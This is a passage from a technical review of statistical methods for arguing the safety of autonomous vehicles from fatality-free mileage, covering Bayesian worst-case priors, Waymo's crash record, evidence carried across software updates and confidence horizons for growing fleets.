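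The assessor can remedy this by stating one more belief, if they can defend it, such as that half of the 90% lies between 10⁻¹¹ and the goal. The worst-case prior then has 45% at the floor, 45% at 10⁻¹¹ and 10% just above p. After one death, the claim of 4.12 × 10⁻⁹ needs about 1.8 billion miles instead of 3.9 billion, whether the floor is 10⁻¹⁵ or zero. The extreme result follows from the original beliefs, but few assessors would accept those beliefs once they saw what they imply. If the record is clean, an assessor can leave the lower end of the range vague without weakening the claim, but after one death that vagueness weakens the claim more than any other part of the prior.

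### Making up for one death

Zhao and colleagues also consider a company whose cars have driven n₁ miles without a death, enough to support some claim at the required confidence, and then have a fatal crash. Nothing points to a design fault, so the company attributes the crash to bad luck, keeps its prior beliefs and asks to go on testing. They ask how many further miles without a death, n₂, would restore the same claim at the same confidence. They cite the then-recent Uber crash in Arizona as an example of an accident that could raise this question.

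Supporting the claim of parity with human drivers took 69 million miles before the death and takes a total of 1.56 billion after it, so n₂, the additional miles required, is about 1.49 billion. A company with a longer clean record has usually made a stronger claim, which takes more miles to recover. With θ = 0.9 and a floor of 10⁻¹⁵, n₂ rises to about 66 billion miles when n₁ is around 20 billion, then falls to a low of 8.9 billion when n₁ is about 98 billion. At that point, the worst-case failure rate for a car that meets the goal switches from the floor to the goal itself.

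Beyond that point n₂ rises again, but only towards a limit of 1/ε, or 9.2 billion miles, for every required confidence and every θ. By then the claim p is only slightly above ε. One death multiplies the odds that the car is the bad one by p/ε, which adds about (p − ε)/ε to the log odds, and each clean mile subtracts p − ε. Offsetting one death therefore takes about 1/ε clean miles, which is the average distance between deaths for a car exactly at the goal.

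Zhao and colleagues describe the limit as a ceiling, but it is one only for enormous records. For any clean record a company might plausibly have, the floor still determines n₂.

### What the fleets have recorded

The robotaxi company Waymo has the largest public record. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, mostly in Phoenix (92 million), the San Francisco Bay Area (82 million) and Los Angeles (67 million), and the rest in Austin and Atlanta. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that the fleet has more than 4,000 cars and drove 50 million of those miles after the end of March. At that pace it drives about 200 million miles a year, roughly nine times the annual mileage RAND assumed for its 100 cars.

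Waymo reports that its vehicles have 82% fewer crashes with any injury, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or a death, than human drivers on surface streets in the same areas. The method comes from peer-reviewed papers by Waymo's researchers. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* summarises the 2025 paper, which covered 56 million miles and found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an outside research body funded by American insurers, studied about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than for human drivers. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers*, the institute could calculate a meaningful rate only for Waymo, because no other company volunteered its mileage. It counted 50 crashes of comparable severity for Cruise and 10 for Zoox,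 but none of the formulas can be applied to a crash count without the mileage.

Waymo includes deaths in its figure for serious crashes and does not report them separately, because it has not driven enough miles to detect a significant difference. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) describes three fatal crashes involving driverless Waymos. A January collision of at least five vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, killed one person. A 2025 crash in Arizona killed a motorcyclist. A crash in Dallas in August 2026 killed a pedestrian, but it happened after the mileage record ends and outside the five areas it covers. Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of the three.

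### Waymo's record in the formulas

Neither Waymo nor Zhao and colleagues have published the calculation that follows. It uses n = 271.3 million miles to find the confidence that the pfm is at most 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, the American human rate for 2013. At that rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance. The 2013 rate keeps the results comparable with the earlier mileages, although the national rate changes from year to year. The calculation treats all the miles as driven by one unchanging car, although Waymo's total pools many software releases.

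The record contains two fatal crashes if we count every crash involving a Waymo, and none if we count only those Waymo caused. The first two CBI columns use θ = 0.9 and the hundredfold goal. The last column uses a prior better suited to counting every crash. It assumes 90% confidence that the pfm is at most half the human rate, and sets the lowest possible pfm at a tenth of the human rate.

| Fatal crashes counted | Classical confidence | CBI, floor 10⁻¹⁵ | CBI, floor 10⁻¹² | CBI, modest goal and high floor |
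|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.8% | 99.4% | 99.4% | 97.5% |
| 1 | 79% | 0.0016% | 1.6% | 93% |
| 2 | 57% | about 1 in 700 billion | 0.00015% | 56% |

In the top row, Waymo was about a week's driving short of RAND's requirement of 275 million fatality-free miles at the end of June 2026. Under CBI, an assessor who began with 10% confidence would have only 67% after the zero-death record.

With two deaths, no column comes near 95% confidence. To reach it with no further deaths, the classical method would need a total of about 578 million miles and the modest prior about 546 million, which Waymo could reach in well under two years at its recent pace. With the hundredfold goal and the floor at 10⁻¹⁵, the total is 3.0 billion miles, which would take about 14 more years. But the modest prior is no safer to rely on than the others. An assessor who gave it only 50% confidence at the start would finish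 at 13%.

The confidence also depends on the human benchmark. If the human rate were 20% higher, the classical confidence after two deaths would be 69% instead of 57%. Waymo advises against using a national average because crash rates vary so much from place to place. Its benchmark for serious crashes is 0.39 per million miles in San Francisco and 0.15 in Los Angeles.

Serious crashes are a useful test of the floor because the data leave little doubt about the answer. Waymo's percentages imply about three crashes with a serious injury or a death over 271 million miles, where human drivers would have had about 58. A classical test makes it practically certain that the cars do better than that benchmark. An assessor who used CBI with θ = 0.9, a goal a hundred times better than the benchmark and a floor of 10⁻¹⁵ would report between 84% and 93% confidence, depending on how the benchmark is rounded.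 That is about as confident as the assessor was before the first mile. Raising the floor to 10⁻¹² brings the figure to practically 100%. Nobody would defend a floor of 10⁻¹⁵ for serious injuries, and this result is the clearest sign that a badly chosen floor can outweigh the evidence.

### Which deaths to count

The Arizona death shows why the count is disputed, since it is hard to see what a better automated driver could have done to prevent it. The Arizona Daily Star's *Data* article on Waymo's Phoenix crashes recounts the federal incident report from September 2025. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and fell into the road, where an oncoming car hit the motorcyclist and drove off.

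Waymo nonetheless counts every crash regardless of fault, mainly because the human rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ includes people whom other drivers hit. A fair comparison has to include such people for the robotaxi too. Waymo adds that fault is a legal determination. Counting every crash also captures those that a car contributes to without being to blame, for instance by stopping where nobody expects it to.

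Counting only the deaths that the car caused would remove both fatal crashes from the record, but it would also require a lower human benchmark, because keeping the old one would make the car look better than the evidence warrants. If human drivers were at fault in half of their fatal crashes, a figure chosen only for illustration, p would fall to 5.45 × 10⁻⁹. With no deaths counted, the record of 271.3 million miles would then give 77% classical confidence, and the classical requirement would double to about 550 million miles. CBI with θ = 0.9 and the hundredfold goal would give 97.5% confidence.

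Even if every crash is counted on both sides, the human and fleet rates count different things. The RAND rate is deaths per mile, whereas a fleet counts its own vehicles in fatal crashes, and one crash often involves several vehicles. Waymo gives a national average of about 1.8 vehicles per police-reported crash. If fatal crashes had the same ratio and each killed one person, the human rate would be nearly 2 × 10⁻⁸ vehicles in fatal crashes per mile, and the classical confidence after two deaths would rise from 57% to 90%. The true ratio for fatal crashes may well differ.

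The counting rule also determines which goals and floors make sense. If every crash counts, even a faultless driver will sometimes be in a fatal one. In Waymo's simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, but only 82% when it replaced the other driver. As a rough estimate, if about half of fatal involvements are of the second kind, about 9% would remain, which puts the floor near a tenth of the human rate, as in the last column of the table. A goal of a hundredth of the human rate would then lie below the floor, so nobody could be 90% confident of meeting it.

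If only crashes the vehicle causes count, the floor can be much lower, but 10⁻¹⁵ still looks too low. Understanding AI, a newsletter, examined the 45 most serious Waymo crashes over a period of months, when the fleet's record had reached 96 million miles. It judged that the crash most clearly Waymo's fault was one in which a wheel came off, injuring someone. One event is thin evidence for a rate, but if mechanical failures this severe happen about once in 96 million miles, a floor of 10⁻¹⁵ would mean that they kill about once in ten million occurrences.

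An assessor who settles these questions after a crash will be tempted to choose the rule that preserves the claim, and the table shows how much difference that choice would make. An assessor may face it soon. Wong (2026), in *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3*, reported that a collision involving two Waymos on 16 November left one person with life-threatening injuries, and that police were still investigating.

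## Carrying evidence over to new software or a new city

The Waymo calculation treated the 271.3 million miles as if one unchanging car had driven them all. Next month's cars may run newer software and may operate in a new city. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) explain in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* that IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronic systems, accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions. Under a strict reading of this rule, the earlier miles would not count. Salako and colleagues think the rule may be too severe. A small change can ruin a system's reliability but rarely does, so the old record is still some evidence, though it is hard to say how much.

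### Two failure rates instead of one

Zhao and colleagues replace the single unknown pfm with two, X for the old version and Y for the new one. The test record is n_A fatality-free miles with the old version and n_B with the new. The same model covers a move between cities, with X as the car's pfm in the first city and Y as its pfm in the second. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, had already studied a replacement thought to be better, but they estimated its expected failure rate and used operating evidence only from the new system.

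The assessor keeps the earlier beliefs about the old version, with prior confidence θ that X is at most the engineering goal ε, and adds one belief about the change:

P(Y ≤ X) = φ

So φ is the confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one. The assessor states nothing else about Y except that it cannot lie below the floor p_l. The posterior confidence in the new version is

P(Y ≤ p | n_A, n_B) = ∫∫_{y ≤ p} (1 − x)^{n_A} (1 − y)^{n_B} dF(x, y) / ∫∫ (1 − x)^{n_A} (1 − y)^{n_B} dF(x, y)

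where F is now a joint prior for the two rates. The old miles appear only in the factor for x, so they can affect the claim about Y only through whatever the prior says about how the two rates are related.

### The three-point worst case

Theorem 2 gives the worst-case prior. Its proof divides the possible pairs of rates into seven regions and reduces each region to a single point, as in the single-version proof. Four of the regions end up empty. For a claimed bound p above the goal, and φ greater than 1 − θ, the remaining three are these:

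| Prior probability | Old version's pfm | New version's pfm | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ + θ − 1 | ε | ε | The old version met its goal and the update did no harm |
| 1 − θ | just above p | just above p | The old version was too dangerous and the new one is just as bad |
| 1 − φ | p_l | just above p | The old version was almost perfect and the update spoiled it |

Only the first row satisfies the claim. Clean miles with the old version make the second row less likely, but not the third, where the old version practically never kills anyone and would have produced a clean record anyway. Only miles driven by the new version can make the third row less likely.

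Since the floor is so close to zero, the posterior odds are approximately

(φ + θ − 1) e^(−ε(n_A + n_B)) / [(1 − θ) e^(−p(n_A + n_B)) + (1 − φ) e^(−p n_B)]

In the running example with θ = 0.9, the old version needs 69 million fatality-free miles for 95% confidence. If φ is 1, the last term vanishes, and the formula becomes the single-version one with n_A + n_B miles. The old miles then count in full, so if the old version has driven its 69 million, the new version needs none of its own. Pooling the miles of many Waymo releases therefore amounts to assuming φ = 1 at every update.

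If φ is 0.99, the three prior probabilities are 0.89, 0.1 and 0.01. The old miles reduce the second to about 0.047 and leave the third unchanged. The odds in favour of the claim are then about 15.5 to 1, and reaching the required 19 to 1 takes about 19 million fatality-free miles with the new version. For φ = 0.8, Zhao and colleagues report about 170 million miles, but their formula gives 177 million.

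The next table applies the formula to other values of φ. Its last column shows how many miles the new version would need if the old one had never been driven.

| Confidence φ that the new version is no worse | Worst-case confidence in the new version at release | Further miles for 95% confidence, after 69 million old miles | Miles for 95% confidence with no old miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 0 | 69 million |
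| 0.99 | 94% | 19 million | 79 million |
| 0.95 | 90% | 73 million | 112 million |
| 0.9 | 84% | 117 million | 144 million |
| 0.8 | 74% | 177 million | 194 million |

The old record saves 60 million miles of testing when φ is 0.99 and 17 million when φ is 0.8.

### When the old record supports nothing

If φ is at most 1 − θ, the worst-case confidence in the new version is zero, whatever the test record. Two beliefs held with probabilities θ and φ are both true with probability at least φ + θ − 1. Only the part of the prior where both are true guarantees a good new version, and when θ and φ add up to 1 or less, that part can have zero probability.

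Suppose θ = 0.9 and φ = 0.1. The 10% chance that the new version is no worse could coincide with the 10% chance that the old version missed its goal, and both versions would then be equally dangerous. In the other 90% of cases, the old version is good and the new one is worse, and the stated beliefs allow it to be worse than p. Every possibility in this prior violates the claim, so no amount of driving can support it. The case is hardly practical, since nobody would release an update with a 90% chance of being worse, but it shows that the model's only prior support for the new version comes from the old one.

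### Why not start from scratch?

An assessor with φ = 0.8 might reasonably object to the 177 million miles. The old version needed only 69 million, so the new version apparently needs more testing than a car with no history, even though it is probably safer than a car that has already passed. Zhao and colleagues imagine an assessor asking why they shouldn't ignore the old version and φ and assess the new version from scratch.

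They answer that discarding knowledge may be unwise, although comparing the results with and without it can be informative. They add that the old version benefited from 90% prior confidence that it met the engineering goal, whereas the assessor has claimed only that the new version is probably no worse.

The second answer is stronger, and the last column of the table shows why. The stated beliefs guarantee only φ + θ − 1, or 70%, prior confidence in the new version. An assessor who starts from scratch with 70% confidence needs 194 million miles, so the old record helps a little. The 69 million figure applies only if the assessor can defend 90% confidence in the new version directly, in which case they should add that belief to the model.

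### Too good to be true

More fatality-free miles with the old version reduce the testing that the new version needs, but only up to a point. With φ = 0.8, the requirement falls to a minimum of about 161 million new miles when the old version has driven about 360 million, then rises without limit as the old version's mileage grows.

The third row of the worst-case prior causes this. After billions of clean miles, the record fits an almost perfect old version better than a good one that would kill someone about once in 9.2 billion miles. But the prior pairs an almost perfect old version with a bad new one, so the excellent record counts as evidence that the update did harm.

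The effect is slow at realistic mileages. At φ = 0.8, the worst-case confidence at release peaks at 77% and falls to 54% after 10 billion old miles. At φ = 0.99, the new version needs no testing if the old version's record is between about 93 million and 14 billion miles. No fleet will exceed that range soon, but an assessor may well doubt a model in which more good evidence eventually lowers confidence. Much of the later work tries to remove this effect.

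### Stronger claims of improvement

Salako and colleagues first let the assessor state the 90% belief about both versions. After the same 69 million old miles, this reduces the requirement for φ = 0.95 from 73 million new miles to 47 million, less than the 69 million needed from scratch. If φ is no greater than θ, its exact value doesn't affect the requirement, which is 81 million miles for both φ = 0.8 and φ = 0.9, so the assessor need not justify a precise value but gains nothing from improving it slightly.

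They also formalise the claim of improvement in other ways. In one, the assessor is confident that the old version satisfies some bound and that the new one is no worse. In another, the confidence φ applies separately within each of several ranges of the old rate. These similar-sounding claims lead to different requirements, and the most favourable one depends on the length of the old record. Salako and colleagues warn assessors against choosing the form that gives the best result, which they call unethical and dangerous, and say that the choice must be based on the evidence available beforehand. Under all of these forms, a long enough record with the old version still weakens the case for the new one.

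Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, traced this problem and a related oddity to the worst-case priors. The oddity is that, with 90% confidence in both versions and φ = 0.95, the worst-case confidence in the new version falls to 89.5% after the old version's first clean mile. The beliefs allow a 5% chance that the old version fails on every mile while the new one meets its goal. One clean mile rules out that possibility, which removes some of the probability that had favoured the new version. It then takes about 11 million more clean miles to get back to 90%.

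Their solution is a belief they call unconditional improvement. Under it, the new version is no worse with probability φ *whatever the old version's true rate is*. The earlier belief said only that φ held on average, so the 5% of bad updates could all fall on the best old versions. With unconditional improvement the bad updates are spread evenly, and a long clean record no longer points towards them. As the old record grows, the worst-case odds in favour of the new version approach

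[φ/(1 − φ)] × e^((p − ε) n_B)

This is the single-version formula with φ in place of θ. With φ = 0.95, the confidence at release rises towards 95% as old miles accumulate and does not fall. Under the earlier belief, it peaks at about 94% after roughly 420 million old miles and falls to 85% after 10 billion.

The gain at ordinary mileages is therefore modest, and by this formula the worst-case confidence in the new version at release cannot exceed φ, however long the old version has driven. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues note that a regulator who demands 95% confidence before release could in theory accept the new version without any road testing if φ were at least 0.95. The argument would then rest almost entirely on whatever had justified φ. Their paper proves only the limiting result and leaves the formula for a finite old record to future work.

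Prior confidence that the system is free of faults also helps. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini (2024), in *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability*, combine it with evidence from operation before the change. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, report that this work shows how earlier operation can improve the claims when there is little data from after the change. The three-point prior suggests why. If "meeting the goal" meant a failure rate of exactly zero, failure-free miles could never make an almost perfect old version more likely relative to a merely good one. At φ = 0.8, the confidence at release would rise towards 78% and not fall again. Few people would believe that a learned driving system is free of faults, so this approach suits a simple safety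 subsystem better.

### Winter evidence for summer driving

The most recent version of the model deals with a change of conditions rather than software. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a car that has driven in a city through autumn and winter and will now drive there in spring and summer. They count traffic scenarios instead of miles. In their example the goal is one failure in 10,000 scenarios and the claim is one in 1,000, with 80% confidence that each season meets the goal. They set φ at 0.9 on the grounds that adverse scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving.

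In one analysis, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones. With 200 summer scenarios already completed, the same winter record raises the worst-case confidence from 84.4% to 89.9%.

The percentages look too high for a worst case. The stated beliefs allow a prior that puts 70% probability on a car that just meets the goal in both seasons, 10% on one that is just above the claimed bound in both, 10% on one that never fails in winter but is just above the bound in summer, and 10% on one that always fails in winter but meets the goal in summer. After 1,000 winter and 200 summer scenarios, this prior gives 84.7% confidence, so the worst-case confidence cannot be higher than that. The estimate of how much winter evidence counts toward summer holds up better. The earlier formula of Salako and colleagues treats 1,000 winter scenarios as equivalent to about 160 summer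 ones, so the old evidence counts for roughly a sixth to an eighth as many new scenarios.

Going from 14% and 9% to φ = 0.9 also needs a separate argument. Fewer adverse scenarios make summer safer only if the car fails more often in them and each type of scenario is as dangerous in summer as in winter. A change of season in the same city may nearly meet these conditions. A new city has different junctions, signs and driving habits, so the same type of scenario may be harder there, and some types may be new.

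### How often the software changes

Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues write that autonomous vehicles change frequently, but do not say how often. Zhao and colleagues use the two-variable model only for significant updates, such as a new software architecture or a thoroughly retrained component, and for moves such as starting to operate in another country. For smaller changes, they keep the constant rate as an approximation.

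The time between releases determines whether a version can drive enough miles of its own. At Waymo's recent pace of about 200 million miles a year, a version would drive about 17 million miles in one month and 50 million in three. Suppose the old record is 271.3 million miles with no deaths counted against it. With θ = 0.9 for the old version only, a new version with φ = 0.99 needs no further miles, one with φ = 0.95 needs 22 million, and one with φ = 0.9 needs 88 million. On a monthly schedule, the version with φ = 0.95 would be replaced before it had driven its 22 million miles.

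The risk from updates also accumulates. If each update has a 1% chance of making the car worse, the doubt that the current version is as good as the one from twelve updates ago could reach 12%. With φ at 0.88 and all the earlier miles credited to the oldest version, the requirement would be 106 million new miles, or about six months of driving. This is too strict, because the intermediate versions drove some of the earlier miles, but no published theorem yet handles a chain of changes. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues call this the more general problem and describe their results as a first step towards solving it.

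### What could justify φ for a retrained network

Salako and colleagues describe several situations in which an assessor could defend a high φ. The clearest is an update that only adds an independent safety monitor. The new system can then fail only where the old one also failed, so its failure rate cannot be higher. This holds whatever the old rate was, which makes the update a natural case for unconditional improvement too. Some doubt remains because added safety equipment has occasionally made systems less safe.

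Fixing known faults gives weaker support, because fixes sometimes introduce new bugs. Salako and colleagues suggest basing φ on how often comparable fixes have reduced reliability. Replacing a component with one built by a better process gives even weaker support because, although such components are better in general, the new one may be unusually bad or the old one unusually good.

A retrained network fits none of these descriptions well. Training on new examples can change its response to any input, including those it used to handle correctly, so the set of inputs it fails on may shift instead of shrinking. Developers may also update a vehicle to improve its performance rather than its safety, a case that Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues mention but leave to future work.

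A record of past retraining could supply a value. By the formula that Littlewood and Strigini applied to software projects, a developer would need 98 past updates, all harmless, to expect the next one to be harmless with 99% probability, and 18 for 95%. The developer would have to know that those updates had been harmless. For fatal crashes, that is as hard to establish as the original claim, so in practice the record would have to rely on less serious or simulated crashes.

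Comparing the two versions directly is more promising. Zhao and colleagues mention accelerated testing in simulators before release, libraries of regression tests to check that a new version still passes old tests, and verified safety constraints on learning. They suspect that developers might also have to restrict the training process. They describe a sound argument that every update makes the car more reliable as "yet to be invented, perhaps infeasible".

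*Re-estimation of software reliability after maintenance* explains that reused regression tests give biased estimates of a modified program's reliability, because the changes depend on earlier test results. A network retrained on the scenarios it failed will do well on them. The paper proposes running both versions on random inputs from normal use, treating the old version as a reference, and having people check the cases where the two differ.

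For a car, this would mean replaying recorded journeys with the new software. If no difference in 275 million replayed miles led to a death, the classical formula would give 95% confidence that the update adds fewer deaths per mile than human drivers cause. Simulating that distance is feasible, since Waymo had already simulated more than 10 billion miles by 2020. But the result would not establish φ, which requires that the update add no net risk. The replay also becomes unreliable where the versions behave differently, because the recording doesn't show how other drivers and pedestrians would have reacted if the car had braked earlier or chosen another lane.

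## Claims about a limited amount of future driving

Every claim so far has concerned a failure rate. A regulator deciding whether a fleet may run for another year could instead ask how likely the fleet is to get through that year without a mishap, such as a fatal crash caused by the automated driving. An insurer setting next year's premium needs the same probability. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, regard this probability as what really matters and the failure rate as a mathematical detail of one way to calculate it.

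Claims about a limited future can be much easier to support. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, give the example of a system that will face 10,000 demands in its lifetime. To be 90% sure of no accident, its developer could try to show that the pfd is at most 10⁻⁵. By the classical formula, 95% confidence in that bound takes about 300,000 failure-free demands, thirty times the system's lifetime total. The developer could also argue that the system has a 90% probability of containing no fault that could cause an accident. A system without such faults never fails, so this gives at least 90% confidence of no accident over any number of demands.

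### The probability of having no faults

Strigini and Povyakalo write P_p for the prior probability that a system has no safety-relevant faults, and so has a pfd of exactly zero. Earlier calculations ruled out a pfd of zero because even perfect software cannot prevent a tyre from bursting. P_p concerns only mishaps caused by the design of the driving function, not hardware failures or other drivers' recklessness.

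A claim about faults also depends less on how people use the system. A system's failure rate changes with its operational profile, the mix of situations it operates in, because some situations trigger faults more often. A system without faults handles every situation correctly, so the claim still holds for any use with the same range of demands and the same required responses.

A high P_p alone would satisfy few regulators. Strigini and Povyakalo consider aircraft software with a 90% probability of having no fault that could cause a catastrophe. This arguably meets the aviation rule that such failures should not be expected in the whole life of an aircraft type. But if the remaining 10% included faults that caused a catastrophe on one flight in a hundred, nobody would accept the risk. Failure probabilities this high are realistic. Bishop and colleagues cite early Space Shuttle software that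 had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first Ariane 5 control system, which was certain to destroy the rocket. Evidence of failure-free operation limits how high the failure probability could plausibly be if the software does have faults.

### The least favourable fault

Suppose a system has completed n demands without a mishap and will now face m more. If a faulty version of it would have a pfd of q, Bayes' theorem gives

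P(no mishap in m more demands) = [P_p + (1 − P_p)(1 − q)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [P_p + (1 − P_p)(1 − q)ⁿ]

The assessor has stated only P_p, so the remaining probability, 1 − P_p, could be spread over any pfds above zero. Strigini and Povyakalo prove that the worst case puts all of it on a single pfd, q. If faulty systems had a range of pfds, a failure-free record would make the lower ones more likely and so improve the prediction for future driving. This improvement disappears when all faulty systems have the same pfd.

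The worst q is an intermediate value, low enough that the system would probably not have failed yet but high enough to matter later. A system that fails on nearly every demand would already have failed, so the clean record rules it out, and one that hardly ever fails poses little future risk.

To find it, let s be the chance that the faulty system would have had a clean past, (1 − q)ⁿ, and let h be the ratio of future to past operation, m/n. The chance that the faulty system also has a clean future is sʰ, so the confidence becomes

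[P_p + (1 − P_p)s¹⁺ʰ] / [P_p + (1 − P_p)s]

Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero shows that the confidence is lowest when it equals (1 + h)sʰ. Putting the two expressions together gives an equation for s:

(1 + h)P_p sʰ + h(1 − P_p)s¹⁺ʰ = P_p

For P_p = 0.9 and a future five times as long as the past, the equation is 5.4s⁵ + 0.5s⁶ = 0.9, which gives s = 0.690. The worst-case confidence is then 6 × 0.690⁵, or about 94%.

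In this calculation, a faulty system had a 69% chance of completing the past driving without a mishap, but has only a 16% chance of completing the future driving without one. The clean record lowers the probability that the system is faulty from 10% to about 7.1%. Multiplying this by the 84% chance that a faulty system has a mishap in the future driving gives a 6% risk of a mishap. Since the equation depends on the two distances only through their ratio h, 1,000 clean kilometres support a claim about the next 5,000 exactly as well as a million support one about the next five million.

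Without any prior knowledge, the probability of a future without failures is much lower. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 formula gives 17% for a future five times as long as the past and 50% for one of equal length. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) also uses the 50% figure. For a future of equal length, the worst-case method gives 83% with P_p = 0.5 and 97% with P_p = 0.9. In the 94% example, P_p alone guarantees 90% before the system has run, so the clean record adds only four percentage points.

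Strigini and Povyakalo also warn against using a uniform prior for the faulty case, because here too a short clean record would remove nearly all of the doubt. After 1,000 clean demands, with P_p = 0.9, an assessor using this prior would put the risk of a mishap in the next 5,000 at about 0.009%, compared with 6% in the worst case.

### How far ahead a clean record reaches

A decision-maker can also fix the required confidence and ask how much future operation the record supports. Bishop and colleagues call this amount the confidence horizon. Solving the same equations for P_p, with R as the required confidence, gives

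P_p / (1 − P_p) = [R/(1 − R)] × [h/(1 + h)] × [R/(1 + h)]^(1/h)

This formula reproduces the values that Bishop and colleagues published, which the table shows as percentages. The last column gives the horizon in calendar time for a steadily growing fleet.

| Future operation as a multiple of past operation (h) | P_p needed for 90% confidence | P_p needed for 95% | P_p needed for 99% | Calendar time ahead as a multiple of time past, steadily growing fleet |
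|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 89% | 95% | 99% | 9.05 |
| 10 | 86% | 93% | 99% | 2.32 |
| 5 | 84% | 92% | 98% | 1.45 |
| 3 | 80% | 90% | 98% | 1 |
| 2 | 77% | 88% | 97% | 0.73 |
| 1 | 67% | 82% | 96% | 0.41 |
| 0.6 | 56% | 75% | 94% | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 52% | 72% | 93% | 0.23 |
| 0.2 | 26% | 50% | 86% | 0.10 |
| 0.04 | 0.9% | 7% | 53% | 0.02 |

In the top row, the prior confidence almost equals the required confidence, so the clean record contributes very little. It contributes much more over short horizons. An assessor who is only 50% confident that the system is fault-free can still be 95% confident that it will have no failures over one-fifth as much driving as the clean record covers.

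The amount of future driving a claim can cover is sensitive to the required confidence. With P_p = 0.9, the record supports a claim covering five times as much driving as has already been done at 94% confidence, but only about 3.1 times as much at 95%.

### Fleets that grow

If the fleet stays the same size, the period the claim covers is also h times as long as the time elapsed. With h = 5, two failure-free months support a claim about the remaining ten months of a one-year pilot, and five failure-free years support a claim about the remaining 25 years of a 30-year life.

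A growing fleet uses up its horizon faster, because more vehicles share it. Suppose a factory delivers vehicles at a constant rate and each starts work immediately. After a time t, the number of vehicles is proportional to t and their total operation to t². The record supports a total of h + 1 times the past operation, counting the past itself, and the fleet reaches that total when the elapsed time has grown by a factor of √(h + 1). The time still ahead is therefore

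(√(h + 1) − 1) × t

For h = 5 this is about 1.45t, so one clean year supports a claim about nearly a year and a half more. The production rate cancels out, but the rule holds only while the rate stays constant. In one of the paper's examples, a factory has run for five years and the horizon is 7.2 years. Doubling production at that point cuts the horizon to 5.8 years, and quadrupling it cuts the horizon to 4.5 years. After quadrupling, the fleet needs three more clean years to get back to 7.2.

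Bishop and colleagues also work through an example of a fleet built for restricted places, such as heavy trucks in an open-cast mine. Five vehicles run as a pilot for 24 months, after which 10 new ones enter service every month. They take P_p as 0.92, which gives 95% confidence for h = 5. The pilot accumulates 120 vehicle-months, so it supports a claim about the next 600. The original five vehicles would take ten years to drive that much, but the expanding fleet would take about 10 months. If the company adds three vehicles a month for the first year and ten a month after that, the horizon never falls below 15.4 months.

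The horizon grows again as the clean record lengthens. With h = 5, it covers all the fleet's remaining operation once the vehicles have completed a sixth of their total operation. In this example, that happens roughly 13 years after the pilot begins, in a programme that lasts more than 40 years.

### Restricted vehicles and public roads

A mine truck suits this method because its safety subsystem may have a simple job, such as braking when a laser scanner detects an obstacle. Bishop and colleagues think developers could verify such a subsystem well enough to justify a high P_p, but they do not expect substantial confidence in a pfd of zero for consumer cars driven on all roads. Traffic is too complex for simple checks, and a car must also complete its journeys in a reasonable time. A mine operator can also avoid changing the software and the site, while consumer cars receive frequent updates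 and drive in changing conditions. Whether a high P_p can be justified for learned components depends on the evidence.

For cars on public roads, the paper replaces "no faults" with "a pfd too low to matter yet". The assessor states a probability that the pfd is below a small bound, and uses that probability in place of P_p for as long as a car whose pfd equals the bound would be very unlikely to have a mishap.

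In the paper's example, a decision-maker is 80% confident that the car has no more than one accident in 100 million kilometres, near the average for human drivers. The required confidence is 90%, so the table gives h = 3. Each test vehicle drives 10,000 kilometres a month. Over the first 100 vehicle-months, a car at the bound would have a 1% chance of an accident, which is small compared with the 10% the decision-maker tolerates. One vehicle drives in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third. The fleet then has 13 accident-free vehicle-months, which support 3 × 13 = 39 more, or 4.3 months for nine vehicles.

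The approximation fails as the distances grow. In the running example, there is 90% confidence that the pfm is at most 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the future distance is five times the past distance. The exact worst-case confidence is 94% after a million fatality-free miles, 90.5% after 69 million, and 81% after 275 million. The last figure is so low because even a car that just met its engineering goal would have a 14% chance of causing a death in the next 1.4 billion miles.

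As in the earlier calculations, no amount of clean driving can support a claim stricter than the bound. Bishop and colleagues expect manufacturers to tighten the bound while the fleet is driving, using other evidence such as simulation and verification, but they leave open how far it can be tightened.

For a large fleet, a claim of no mishaps is stricter than a claim of parity with human drivers. Waymo's record illustrates this, although neither Waymo nor Bishop and colleagues have published this calculation. Suppose that none of the deaths in the 271.3 million miles counts against the cars and that one unchanged car drove every mile. The worst-case confidence that the cars will cause no death in the next 200 million miles, about a year's driving, is then 96% with 90% prior confidence in the hundredfold goal, and 84% with 50% prior confidence. Human drivers would have about two deaths over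 that distance.

No car in mass use could satisfy such a claim for long. Even if every vehicle in the United States met the goal of 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per mile, they would together cause about 350 deaths a year. Bishop and colleagues therefore recommend their method for the whole life of restricted vehicles, but only for the early use of cars on public roads.

### After a mishap

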